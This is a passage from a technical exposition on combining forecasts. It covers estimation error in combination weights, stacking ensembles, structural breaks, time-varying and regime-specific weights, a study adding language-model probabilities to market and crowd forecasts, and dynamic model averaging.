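Claeskens and colleagues used simulations to measure how much estimating the weight increases forecast error. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined one forecast based on the latest value with another based on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. The forecasts used the true parameters, so all the estimation error came from the weight. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated best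 weight increased the error variance by 3% to 4% compared with equal weights, close to the $1/T$ from the approximation. Inverse-variance weights, which need no estimate of the correlation, increased it by about 1% at most.

They also tried series in which the forecasts differed in accuracy. In the most unequal case, equal weights gave an error variance of 2.71, against 2.32 for inverse-variance weights and 2.28 for the estimated best weights, a reduction of about 15%. When the accuracies differed less, the estimated best weights were again about 3% worse than equal weights, while inverse-variance weights were slightly better. These results support Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlations when estimating weights. Doing so gives up some possible gain, but the weights are much more stable and can't be negative.

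Forecasters usually estimate the weights and fit the models on overlapping data, so the weights and the forecasts are related. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, although this bias was negligible in their simulations.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott and Liao compare this gain with the estimation error. In the best case for regression, estimating weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations increases the expected squared error by a fraction $(m-1)/T$. Estimated weights beat equal weights only if the possible gain is larger than this increase.

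They looked at forecasts of real US output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions since 1968. They took every group of three forecasters who had all forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. Within the sample, the estimated weights necessarily did at least as well as the average, because the regression fitted them to that data. Outside the sample, the average did better in about half the groups. The groups share forecasters and quarters, so they are far from 6,648 independent tests.

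The survey also suggests why the gains are small. Any two forecasters tended to have similar error variances, and their errors were positively correlated even after Elliott and Liao removed an estimate of the shocks that nobody could have forecast. To see what this implies, they drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative best weights. In the great majority of draws, the best weights improved on equal weights by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, estimating the weights makes the combined forecast 6% worse, which is more than the possible gain in nearly every draw. Even with 200 observations, the loss from estimation exceeded the possible gain in about 90% of draws.

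These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When Elliott and Liao allowed the best weights to be negative, estimated weights often beat equal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, for example, the average squared error was 1.40 with estimated weights and 1.47 with equal weights. It is also reasonable to assume equal variances for professional forecasters, but not for a pool of models. In the small utility's hot months, for example, the weekly rule had an average squared error of 9, more than four times the regression's.

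Under their original assumptions, Elliott and Liao worked out that equal weights do worst when the pool contains a few forecasts with unrelated errors and a larger number that nearly duplicate one another. The best weights are then equal on the first few and zero on the rest. In a simulation with eight forecasts, only two of which should have got any weight, the expected squared error was 1.50 for the best weights and 1.74 for the average of all eight. Regression weights estimated from 100 observations gave 1.61. Choosing the subset whose plain average had the lowest past error gave 1.53, which was better than regression because this method only had to find which forecasts to keep, not how much weight to give each. When seven of the eight should have got weight, the average of all eight was the best of these methods, at 1.16.

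### Noise from the models themselves

Forecasters also have to estimate each model's parameters. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the resulting noise hides the differences between weighting methods. Forecasters normally fit each model to minimise its own loss, then choose weights for the fitted models. Near the best weight, the combination's loss is almost flat, so a small error in the weight has little effect. Small errors in the models' parameters can have a larger effect, because those parameters were chosen to minimise each model's own loss rather than the combination's.

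As a result, standard tests are unlikely to detect that one set of weights is better than another. In one of Frazier and colleagues' simulations, the best weight on the first model was 0.25, but a test of whether equal weights were worse detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. When the fixed weight was truly the best one, the test almost never rejected it, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. A finding of "no significant improvement" over the simple average is therefore weak evidence that the simple average is as good as the alternative.

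This account seems to conflict with that of Claeskens and colleagues, who attribute the problem to estimating the weights, only because the two studies consider different settings. Claeskens and colleagues used 30 observations and fixed the models' parameters at their true values, so only the weight had to be estimated. Frazier and colleagues consider large samples in which the models must be fitted too. Their argument explains why studies often fail to find a significant difference, but not why equal weights would repeatedly have the lower measured error. Error in estimating the weights is still the better explanation for that.

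One proposal is to choose the models' parameters and the weights together, in one step, to minimise the loss of the combination. In large samples this beats equal weights except in trivial cases, and in an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index the forecast combination puzzle disappeared. However, the method requires refitting every model in the pool, so ERCOT could not use it with a vendor's model, and it cannot be applied to the predictions of professional forecasters.

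### Pools that suit an equal average

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, question whether the simple average is as robust as it is reputed to be. Many published comparisons start with forecasts that have already been screened. Stock and Watson, for example, used statistical criteria to choose promising models, and professional forecasters presumably discard their own bad ones. The remaining forecasts are similar in quality, so equal weights are close to the best. Researchers may also be less inclined to write about the simple average when it does badly.

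Without screening, the average depends on which forecasts happen to be in the pool. In the earlier temperature example, the model that included the effect of heat had an expected squared error up to 9 lower than the model that always forecast average demand. An equal average of the two adds a quarter of that gap, or up to 2.25, to the correct model's error, and more data does not reduce this added error. Redundant forecasts also distort the average. Four of ERCOT's six forecasts come from one underlying demand model, so an equal average of the six puts two-thirds of its weight on that model, whether or not its past accuracy justifies that weight.

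Qian and colleagues distinguish two goals that comparisons of weighting methods often mix up. One is to do as well as the best model in the pool without knowing in advance which it is, which they call combining for adaptation. The other is combining for improvement, which means finding a mixture that beats every member. If one model is already correct, as in the temperature example, only the first goal is attainable. For $K$ forecasts and $T$ periods, the unavoidable cost of learning grows in proportion to

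$$\frac{\log K}{T} \quad\text{for adaptation}, \qquad \frac{K\log(1+T/K)}{T} \quad\text{for improvement},$$

where the second expression applies when $T$ is larger than $K^2$. With ten forecasts and 200 periods, the second is about thirteen times the first, leaving aside constants that the theory doesn't pin down. A method that aims for improvement can therefore lose to the simple average because its target was too ambitious for the data.

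Their remedy is to treat the simple average as one more candidate forecast, alongside the individual models and more elaborate combinations, and to weight all of these by performance. If the simple average is hard to beat, it receives most of the weight. The forecaster loses a little accuracy while learning this, but does not have to decide beforehand whether to use the simple average.

### Stacking

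Machine-learning researchers usually call learned combinations stacking. The base models make forecasts for dates they were not trained on, and a second model, the stacker, learns to combine those forecasts into one. Granger and Ramanathan's regression is a simple stacker. A more complex stacker can give a model different weights at different horizons, or use decision trees to combine the forecasts nonlinearly.

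*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 ways of combining eleven base models on 50 datasets. The base models range from a seasonal naive rule to Chronos-Bolt, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of other series. The table gives each method's error relative to that of the median of the eleven forecasts, which did better than their mean. A value below 1 therefore means that the method did better than simple averaging. The table covers point forecasts and forecasts of nine quantiles, which describe the range of likely outcomes.

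| Method | Point forecasts | Quantile forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single model with the best validation score | 1.026 | 1.001 |
| Weights based on each model's past loss | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| Greedy selection | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Linear stacker | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.033 | 1.011 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 |

Greedy selection builds a combination by repeatedly adding the model that reduces the loss most. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model more weight. Multi-layer stacking trains several stackers, then uses greedy selection to combine them, much as Qian and colleagues combine several weighting methods. On average, it was the most accurate method in the table, although it tended to do less well on eleven datasets where the stackers' accuracy varied widely. The nonlinear stacker was no better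 than the median when used alone, but it often received weight in the multi-layer combination because it did very well on a few datasets.

These results contradict the puzzle in its general form, but the gains are modest, at 2.5% for the linear stacker on point forecasts and about 5% on quantiles. The linear figures are also slightly too high, because Bosch and colleagues tried eighteen linear methods and reported the one with the best average rank on the test data. This is another case of the winner's curse, though luck matters less across 50 datasets than on one. Multi-layer stacking benefited less from this selection, because they tried only one version of it. All the tests used a single final stretch of each series, so they provide little evidence of how well the weights would perform over time.

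When Bosch and colleagues removed the five strongest base models, choosing a single model became 5.8% worse than the median on quantile forecasts, while multi-layer stacking was still 5.3% better. Learned combination therefore had its largest advantage over selection when no single model was very strong.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference from the older studies. The 50 datasets contained about 90,000 series and 110 million observations. Bosch and colleagues kept only series at least eight times as long as the forecast horizon. They set aside five validation windows, each one horizon long, and trained every base model once per window, on the data before it. The stackers learned from the resulting forecasts. Multi-layer stacking needs at least two windows, because the final layer must learn from forecasts the stackers made for dates outside their own training data.

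For a daily series with a seven-day horizon, these rules require 56 days of data and produce 35 validation errors per model. Eleven models have ten free weights, so by Elliott and Liao's formula, estimating them from one such series would add about 29% to the squared error, far more than any gain in the table. These datasets average 1,800 series each. If all the series in a dataset of that size share one set of weights, there are 63,000 errors per model and estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the squared error, although the effective number of errors is lower because errors on the same dates tend to move together. A forecaster with only one series would need roughly 200 independent errors to limit the increase for eleven models to 5%. Data from related series can help, but only if similar weights suit them.

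The extra computation is also considerable. Once the base models were trained, the median typically took about a second per dataset, the linear stacker eleven seconds and multi-layer stacking twelve minutes for quantile forecasts. Using fewer validation windows saves time because each base model needs less retraining. With two windows, multi-layer stacking was still the most accurate method, followed by the linear stacker. The nonlinear stacker gained most from additional windows. Choosing a single model worked best with only the latest window. Bosch and colleagues take this as a sign that older data was less representative of the period being forecast, a problem that more history cannot solve if the weights stay fixed.

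## Combining forecasts when the world changes

Combination weights estimated once and then kept fixed work well when the size of each model's errors and the correlations between them stay the same. A structural break or a new regime can change both, and the old weights may then perform worse than equal weights. But instability is also a common reason to combine forecasts. As Wang and colleagues note, models differ in how badly they are misspecified and how fast they adapt, so a break rarely harms all of them equally.

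### Models that fail at different times

A demand model fitted to ten years of data adjusts slowly to a permanent rise in demand. The weekly rule, which copies last week's peak, catches up in seven days. People can adjust even sooner, because they can allow for an announced policy change before it affects the data. *Forecast Combinations* (Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann, 2010) compares professional forecasts with time-series models for 14 US economic variables at four horizons from 1989 to 2006. An equal-weighted average of the professional forecasts beat every time-series model in 36 of the 56 cases. Adding the model forecasts to that average did not systematically improve it, so combining different kinds of forecast does not guarantee a better one.

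The best-known analysis of combination under breaks is by Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*. They consider a sudden change in the mean of a variable, which they call a deterministic shift, or a location shift in the version published in 2004. Suppose demand depends on temperature $x$ and humidity $z$, both measured as deviations from their usual levels:

$$y_t = \beta_x x_t + \beta_z z_t + e_t.$$

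One forecaster has a model with temperature only, and another has a model with humidity only. On the forecast date, average humidity jumps by $\tau$ while average temperature stays where it was. The temperature model misses the jump, so its forecast is too low by $\beta_z\tau$. The humidity model includes the jump but overreacts. Humid days used to be hot days too, so its coefficient on humidity is $\beta_z + \beta_x\pi$, where $\pi$ is the slope from a regression of temperature on humidity. Its forecast is too high by $\beta_x\pi\tau$. An equal average of the two is off by only

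$$\tfrac12(\beta_z - \beta_x\pi)\,\tau.$$

Hendry and Clements checked this in simulations with 20 past observations and 50,000 repetitions. The numbers below are average squared errors from runs in which both effects equal 1, the correlation between the two variables is 0.75, and $x$ is one and a half times as variable as $z$.

| Shift in the mean of $z$ | Model with $z$ only | Model with $x$ only | Equal average | Estimated best weights |
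|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| One standard deviation | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Two standard deviations | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The estimated weights are slightly better than equal ones without a shift, but worse after one because they were fitted to errors that the models no longer make.

This set-up favours averaging because the two biases have opposite signs. If the correlation is −0.75 instead, both models forecast too low, and after a shift of one standard deviation the average has a squared error of 1.94, against 1.64 for the better model. With no correlation, the humidity model is unbiased, and after a shift of two standard deviations its squared error is 1.47, against 1.76 for the average. In each of these cases the average still has a smaller error than the worse model, which is why Hendry and Clements describe averaging as a form of insurance.

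A regression on both variables would do better than any of these combinations, so averaging is for forecasters who cannot build one. The demand equation has not changed, only the humidity that goes into it, so the regression's error variance would be close to that of $e_t$, which is 0.16 here. Hendry and Clements accept that pooling the information should beat pooling the forecasts after a break of this kind.

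The average can also be more accurate than either model over a long period without being more accurate in every part of it. If temperature shifts in a later year, the better of the two models becomes the worse one, but the average never has the full error of whichever model is currently failing. Estimated weights can do badly here because the model with the best recent record may be the one that no break has hit yet, so it gets the most weight just before a break hits it.

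Structural breaks are at best a partial explanation for the success of combination. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann simulated data from models estimated on US economic series, with and without breaks, to see whether simple combinations would do better than the best single model, as they do in real forecasts. The simulations without breaks could not reproduce this pattern, and adding breaks brought the results "modestly closer" to it.

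Correcting each model may also work better than combining them. In the British gas, electricity and water example, correcting the exponential trend for its average past error beat the mixture of the two trends. Hendry and Clements found that no mixture with positive weights improves on the corrected exponential, even after correcting the straight line in the same way. Forecasting each year's change in output instead of its level does better still, with a sum of squared errors of 59.0 for the exponential model, against 78.8 for the original mixture. Castle, Clements and Hendry also recommend methods that make a single model robust to breaks, which they consider the main cause of forecast failure. They think misspecified models do relatively little harm while conditions stay the same.

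### A model that looks redundant

One forecast encompasses another if the best combination of the two puts no weight on the second. The second then contains nothing useful that the first lacks. Hendry and Clements give a counterexample to the intuitive rule of testing for this and dropping any forecast that is encompassed.

Economists often use equilibrium-correction models, which pull each forecast towards a long-run relationship estimated from past data. In stable times, such a model may encompass a crude one that only projects recent changes. When the long-run relationship shifts, both models miss the shift at first. The crude model soon recovers because it doesn't use a long-run level, but the equilibrium-correction model keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old level and can err in the same direction for many periods. A forecaster who had dropped the crude model would be left with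 the less accurate one after the shift.

A numerical example shows the benefit of keeping an encompassed model. Suppose daily demand varies independently around 60 GW with a variance of 1. Model A always forecasts 60 and has an expected squared error of 1. Model B repeats yesterday's demand and has an expected squared error of 2. Giving B a weight $b$ and A the rest raises the combined error to $1+b^2$, so A encompasses B. If the mean then rises to 63 and nobody refits A, A's error rises to 10, while B's error jumps for one day and then returns to 2. An equal average of the two has an error of 1.25 before the rise and 3.5 once B has adjusted.

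If a fraction $p$ of all days comes after the rise, and the single bad day is left out, the average errors are $1+9p$ for A, 2 for B and $1.25+2.25p$ for the equal average. The equal average has the lowest error when $p$ is between about 4% and 33%. Below that range A alone is best, and above it B alone is best. The choice also depends on how quickly someone notices the shift and refits A, because refitting A sooner keeps $p$ small.

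The example doesn't justify keeping every model. Hendry and Clements suggest combining forecasts with a median or trimmed mean, so that one very bad forecast cannot spoil the result.

### Shortening the memory of the weights

A forecaster who expects change can let old errors count for less. The simplest weights that do this are inverse-error weights with a forgetting factor $\delta$ slightly below one:

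$$w_{i,t} = \frac{1/S_{i,t}}{\sum_j 1/S_{j,t}}, \qquad S_{i,t} = \sum_{s \le t} \delta^{\,t-s}\, e_{i,s}^2 .$$

Here $e_{i,s}$ is the error of model $i$ on date $s$, and the sum includes only errors known by date $t$. With $\delta = 1$, every past error counts equally. The alternative is to use a rolling window of past errors.

A short memory adapts sooner, but it leaves fewer errors to average over. A forgetting factor $\delta$ produces as much noise as an ordinary average of

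$$n = \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

errors. For two equally good models with independent, normally distributed errors, the weight should be one half, and its standard deviation around one half is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. This noise raises the variance of the combined error by a fraction of about $1/n$.

The small utility's weekly rule and regression show the other side of the trade-off. In mild months, the weekly rule's average squared error is 1 and the regression's is 4, so the weekly rule should have a weight of 0.8. In hot months, the errors are 9 for the weekly rule and 2 for the regression, so the weekly rule's weight should fall to 0.18. The last two columns of the table count the days from the start of the hot season, using the average errors without noise.

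| Forgetting factor | Equivalent number of errors | Cost of noise in the weights | Days until the regression has the larger weight | Days until hot days make up 90% of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.5% | 36 | 230 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 2.6% | 7 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 5% | 4 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 11% | 2 | 11 |

A factor of 0.99 adds little noise to the weights, but the hot season lasts only 122 days and ends long before the record adjusts to it. A factor of 0.80 adjusts within days but makes the weights noisy all year. Something near 0.95 looks sensible for this utility. A rolling window of 39 days has the same noise as 0.95 and takes 12 days instead of 7 to put the regression ahead, but after 39 days it no longer includes any data from the mild season.

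The choice is much harder with quarterly data, because thirty-nine errors take almost ten years to collect and a window that long may include several breaks. This may be why Stock and Watson got their best results from the combinations that responded least to recent performance. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann also weighted professional forecasters by their inverse squared errors, but equal weights appeared to do better.

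The same trade-off arises inside each model, since someone must decide how much old data to fit it on. It may seem obvious to use only data from after a break. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that some data from before the break can improve the forecast. Take a model that simply forecasts average demand. Demand has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around its mean, and the mean shifted by $\Delta$ exactly $n$ days ago. If the forecaster adds $m$ days from before the shift, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

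$$\left(\frac{m}{m+n}\right)^2 \Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m+n}.$$

The first term is the bias from the old data, and the second is the noise that more data reduces. The old days help as long as

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac1m + \frac1n .$$

Ten days after a shift of $0.3\sigma$, it is best to add 12 or 13 days of data from before the shift, which reduces the error of the estimated mean by 28%. The forecast improves by only about 2.5%, because most of its error is daily variation that no estimate of the mean can remove. After a shift of a full standard deviation, the old data is almost useless. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* similarly derives that, when regimes recur, the best forecast still gives some weight to observations from other regimes.

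Forecasters seldom know the date or size of a break, so they cannot apply the formula directly. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed either choosing the window that best forecast later data, or fitting one model on windows of several lengths and combining the forecasts. Combining forecasts avoids relying on a single break date.

### Weights that drift and weights that switch

A forgetting factor is a rule of thumb. A more formal approach treats the best weight as an unknown quantity that moves. Nobuhiko Terui and Herman van Dijk (2002) let the weights follow a random walk, in which each day's value is yesterday's plus a random step. For two forecasts,

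$$y_t - f_{2,t} = w_t\,(f_{1,t}-f_{2,t}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta_t .$$

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, revises the estimated weight after each outcome in proportion to the error of the combined forecast. The revision also depends on how far the two forecasts disagreed, and it can be large when they disagreed widely. When they agree, the outcome carries no information about the weight, so the estimate does not change. A forgetting factor on squared errors does not account for this disagreement.

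If the disagreement stays roughly constant, though, the filter behaves much like a forgetting factor. With error variances of 1 and 2, a correlation of 0.5 and daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.02, the equivalent factor is about 0.974. The forecaster still has to choose or estimate the step size, which in effect sets the memory length. Dynamic model averaging, a Bayesian method, also uses forgetting factors.

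Random-walk weights suit gradual change. When conditions alternate, a forecaster can keep two sets of weights and switch between them. Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta (1994), in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights*, considered abrupt switches and smooth transitions. A smooth transition between the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ has the form

$$w_t = w_A + (w_B - w_A)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s_t-c)}},$$

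where $s_t$ is a signal known when the forecaster makes the forecast, such as tomorrow's predicted temperature. The weight moves from $w_A$ to $w_B$ as the signal passes $c$, and a large $\gamma$ makes the move abrupt. In two empirical examples these weights gave smaller squared errors out of sample, some of them substantially smaller. Two examples are too few to tell how often the method helps, and the forecaster must find a signal that really tracks the regime.

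*Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2005) presents a method that does not need a signal. It treats the regime as a hidden state that changes with fixed probabilities, and the forecaster infers it from the data. The utility could infer it from its two models' errors. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the hot regime has begun, and today the weekly rule is wrong by 3 GW and the regression by 1 GW. If the errors are normal and independent, this pair is about 23 times as likely in the hot regime as in the mild one, so the probability rises to 54% in one day. A forgetting factor of 0.95 would have moved the weights only part of the way. The method reacts this quickly because it assumes that the utility already knows how large the errors are in each regime.

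Elliott and Timmermann combined survey forecasts with time-series forecasts, and their method performed well for a variety of economic variables. The best weights varied significantly over time, so neither kind of forecast encompassed the other throughout. Regime-switching models of the economy itself have a poorer record. *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* lists studies of exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices in which such models fit past data well but often forecast worse than simple benchmarks. Switching weights could disappoint for the same reason, since a regime is much easier to recognise afterwards than in time to use it in a forecast.

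### Whether good forecasters stay good

Any weighting based on past errors assumes that relative accuracy lasts for a while. Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann (2006) tested this in *Persistence in Forecasting Performance and Conditional Combination Strategies*, using linear and nonlinear models for a large set of economic variables from the G7 countries. They found that models ranked near the top or bottom for accuracy had a strong tendency to stay there.

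Their combination method uses this without relying on exact ranks. It sorts the models into a few groups by past performance, averages the forecasts within each group, estimates weights for the group averages, and then moves those weights partway towards equality. Grouping leaves far fewer weights to estimate. With 60 models and 100 past errors, estimating individual weights would add about 59% to the squared error by Elliott and Liao's formula, whereas estimating weights for three groups would add about 2%. A model that luck has moved from tenth place to fifth probably stays in the same group, in which case the change in rank has no effect.

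Persistence may be weaker in financial markets. In *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg used Aiolfi and Timmermann's method to measure persistence among models that forecast expected returns. Most groups of models tended to keep their rank, but the top groups did not. The worst models also often became the best in the following period. On average, an investor did best by relying on mid-ranked models.

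Timmermann has argued that copying by other traders could explain this, though luck could too. Whether models' relative performance persists matters for choosing a routing set as well as for setting weights. Dropping the worst group of models is fairly safe for a pool like the one Aiolfi and Timmermann studied. If the worst models often become the best, the forecaster needs a way to bring dropped models back.

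### What separate weights for each regime can gain

Separate weights improve a forecast only if they reduce loss by more than the error in estimating them adds. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the possible reduction exactly for Brier loss on yes-or-no events. The same algebra applies to the squared error of a point forecast.

Let $g$ be the forecast already in use and $f$ a second forecast. Write $d = f-g$ for their disagreement and $e = g-y$ for the error of the first. The combined forecast is $g + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the second forecast. In regime $k$, let $A_k$ be the average of $d^2$ and $M_k$ the average of $d \times e$. The expected loss is

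$$R_k(\lambda) = E_k[(e+\lambda d)^2] = E_k[e^2] + 2\lambda M_k + \lambda^2 A_k .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda_k^* = -M_k/A_k$, which reduces the loss by $M_k^2/A_k$. The second forecast is useful, even if it is no more accurate than the first, when it tends to lie below the first when the first is too high and above it when the first is too low. A large disagreement between the two does not help if it is unrelated to the first forecast's errors.

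Completing the square turns the loss into

$$R_k(\lambda) = R_k(\lambda_k^*) + A_k(\lambda-\lambda_k^*)^2,$$

the same relation as $V(w) = V(w^*) + D(w-w^*)^2$, with $A_k$ in place of $D$. Now suppose that regime $k$ occurs a fraction $\pi_k$ of the time and the forecaster must use one weight in all regimes. Averaging the loss over the regimes and minimising it gives

$$\lambda_G^* = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k A_k \lambda_k^*}{\sum_k \pi_k A_k}.$$

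The best single weight is an average of the regimes' own best weights, in which a regime counts for more if it is common or if the forecasts disagree widely in it. Putting this weight into the loss and subtracting the loss under separate weights leaves

$$\text{gain} = \sum_k \pi_k A_k\,(\lambda_k^*-\lambda_G^*)^2 .$$

The gain from using separate weights for each regime depends on how far apart the regimes' best weights are. A storm season that doubles every model's errors raises the losses but doesn't change the best weights, so separate weights for that season would gain nothing.

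If the errors of the utility's weekly rule and regression are unrelated, the best weight on the weekly rule is 0.80 in one regime and 0.18 in the other, while the best single weight is 0.48. Using separate weights instead of the single one reduces the average squared error from 1.75 to 1.08. Few real problems have regimes as different as these.

The identity describes the best possible weights, and estimated weights will gain less. Tiwari and colleagues limit the loss by shrinkage, which means pulling each regime's estimate towards the estimate from all the data:

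$$\tilde w_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,\hat w_G + \alpha_k\,\hat w_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+50}.$$

Here $\hat w_G$ holds the global weights, $\hat w_k$ the weights fitted to regime $k$ alone, and $n_k$ the number of past outcomes in that regime. A regime with no history uses the global weights. With 50 outcomes, the two estimates count equally, and with 1,900 the regime's own estimate counts for 97%. The constant 50 is a fixed choice, and other values changed the results very little.

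### Markets, crowds and language models

Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to 4,974 questions with known answers, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates. Each question had an external forecast from one of nine sources: two prediction markets (where people trade on outcomes), two forecasting crowds, and five sets of statistical forecasts. The researchers treated each source as a regime. Four language models also gave a probability for every question without seeing the external forecast or searching for information. The researchers set the weights for each question using only questions whose answers were already known at the time.

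The table gives the average Brier loss. Calibration means adjusting stated probabilities to match how often such events have happened. The reference forecast uses a logistic curve for this, and isotonic calibration uses a rising step function.

| Forecast | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.09461 |
| External forecast, logistic calibration (reference) | 0.07573 |
| External forecast, isotonic calibration | 0.07556 |
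| External forecast and language models, one set of weights, isotonic calibration | 0.07428 |
| The same with separate, shrunken weights for each source | 0.07319 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate flexible method | 0.07302 |

The best language model had a loss 25% higher than the reference, yet the full method improved on the reference by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The total improvement was 0.00254, of which the change in calibration contributed 0.00017, adding the language models 0.00128, and using separate weights 0.00109. The interval for the gain from separate weights runs from 0.00033 to 0.00186, so it includes gains below 0.001, which Tiwari and colleagues had decided beforehand would be of little practical interest. More flexible methods, which let the weights vary from question to question, were not significantly better.

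Language models helped least where many people had contributed to the external forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. For Polymarket, the largest source, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Large markets may leave little for a model to add, although participation does not measure accuracy and could be a proxy for something else.

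The study also tested showing the language models the external forecast before they answered. This reduced their own loss from 0.102 to 0.098, but it also cut the maximum gain from combining forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the external ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Choosing models only by their individual accuracy would therefore favor the version that adds less to a combination.

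Tiwari and colleagues held back 1,173 later questions, starting on 26 February 2026, for a final check. The improvement on these questions was 0.00227, close to the original 0.00254, but its interval ran from −0.00040 to 0.00494, so the result is inconclusive. They estimate that a reliable test of an effect this size needs about 1,800 separate events, and the final set had 947. The language models made all their forecasts retrospectively. The questions date from at least a month after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the models had already seen the answers.

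### From sources to periods

Sources are easier to handle as regimes than time periods are, because the forecaster always knows which source a question comes from and all nine sources supply outcomes at the same time. Time periods come one after another, and the forecaster isn't told when one ends.

The identity carries over because its derivation doesn't depend on what divides the cases. It gives the most that separate weights for mild and hot months could gain if the forecaster always knew the regime. Shrinkage also keeps the same form. When a regime first appears, $n_k$ is zero and the forecaster starts with the global weights. After 30 hot days, the hot season's own weights count for 38%. At the start of the second summer, with 122 days on record, they count for 71%, whereas with a forgetting factor the season's weights would have to be estimated again. But the constant of 50 came from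 questions about mostly separate events, and a larger one may suit a time series better because its errors tend to cluster.

If the forecaster does not know the regime but can assign a probability to each one, replacing $\pi_k$ with those probabilities in the formula for $\lambda_G^*$ gives the best weight for the day. When the mild and hot regimes are equally likely, the weekly rule should get a weight of 0.375. This is below the midpoint of the best weights for the two regimes, 0.80 and 0.18, because the two models disagree more in hot weather, so a wrong weight adds more error then.

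A forecaster who switches outright between the two sets of weights runs a larger risk. Using the mild weights on a hot day adds 4.2 to the expected squared error, and using the hot weights on a mild day adds 1.9. If mistakes are equally likely in both seasons, switching beats a single fixed weight only when the forecaster identifies the regime correctly on at least three days out of four. A forecaster who recognises each change of season a month late meets that standard but loses about three-quarters of the gain.

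## Updating the weights as each outcome arrives

Statisticians and computer scientists have separately developed ways to adjust the weights without knowing how large each model's errors are in each regime. The forecaster starts with equal weights and revises them after every outcome, using only the current weights and the latest losses. The two fields use nearly the same formulas, but statisticians treat each weight as the probability that a model is currently the right one. Computer scientists prove a limit on how much worse the forecaster can do than the best model, without assigning probabilities to the models.

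### Dynamic model averaging

Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed their method for a steel mill that thins metal strip between rollers. Each day, or each sample of strip, has two steps. Let $\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}$ be the probability of model $k$ once the outcome of day $t-1$ is known. The prediction step raises every probability to a forgetting factor $\alpha$ just below one, adds a tiny constant $c$ and rescales so that the total is one:

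$$\pi_{t|t-1,k} = \frac{\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}^{\alpha} + c}{\sum_j \left(\pi_{t-1|t-1,j}^{\alpha} + c\right)}.$$

This moves the probabilities slightly closer together, because the right model may have changed overnight. The forecast for day $t$ is the average of the models' forecasts with these probabilities as weights. When the outcome $y_t$ arrives, the update step multiplies each probability by the model's predictive likelihood $p_k(y_t)$, the density that its forecast had given to the value that occurred:

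$$\pi_{t|t,k} = \frac{\pi_{t|t-1,k}\;p_k(y_t)}{\sum_j \pi_{t|t-1,j}\;p_j(y_t)}.$$

Suppose the small utility uses only its weekly rule and its regression, with normal errors whose variances are 1 and 4, as in the mild months. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.99 and leaves out $c$. The table shows how the probabilities change over the last mild day and the first hot one.

| Step | Weekly rule | Regression |
|---|---|---|
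| Starting probabilities | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Weights for the last mild day | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| After errors of 1 GW and 2 GW | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| Weights for the first hot day | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| After errors of 3 GW and 1 GW | 0.301 | 0.699 |

On the mild day, the outcome was twice as likely under the weekly rule as under the regression. On the hot day, it was about 40 times as likely under the regression, because the weekly rule's forecast had a stated variance of 1 and so should almost never miss by 3 GW.

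If $c$ is zero, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a discounted sum of their past performance:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{n|n,k}}{\pi_{n|n,l}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha^{\,n-t}\,\ln\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_l(y_t)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, performance from twenty periods ago keeps about 82% of its original weight, compared with 36% when $\alpha=0.95$. With $\alpha=1$, past performance keeps its full weight and the method becomes ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

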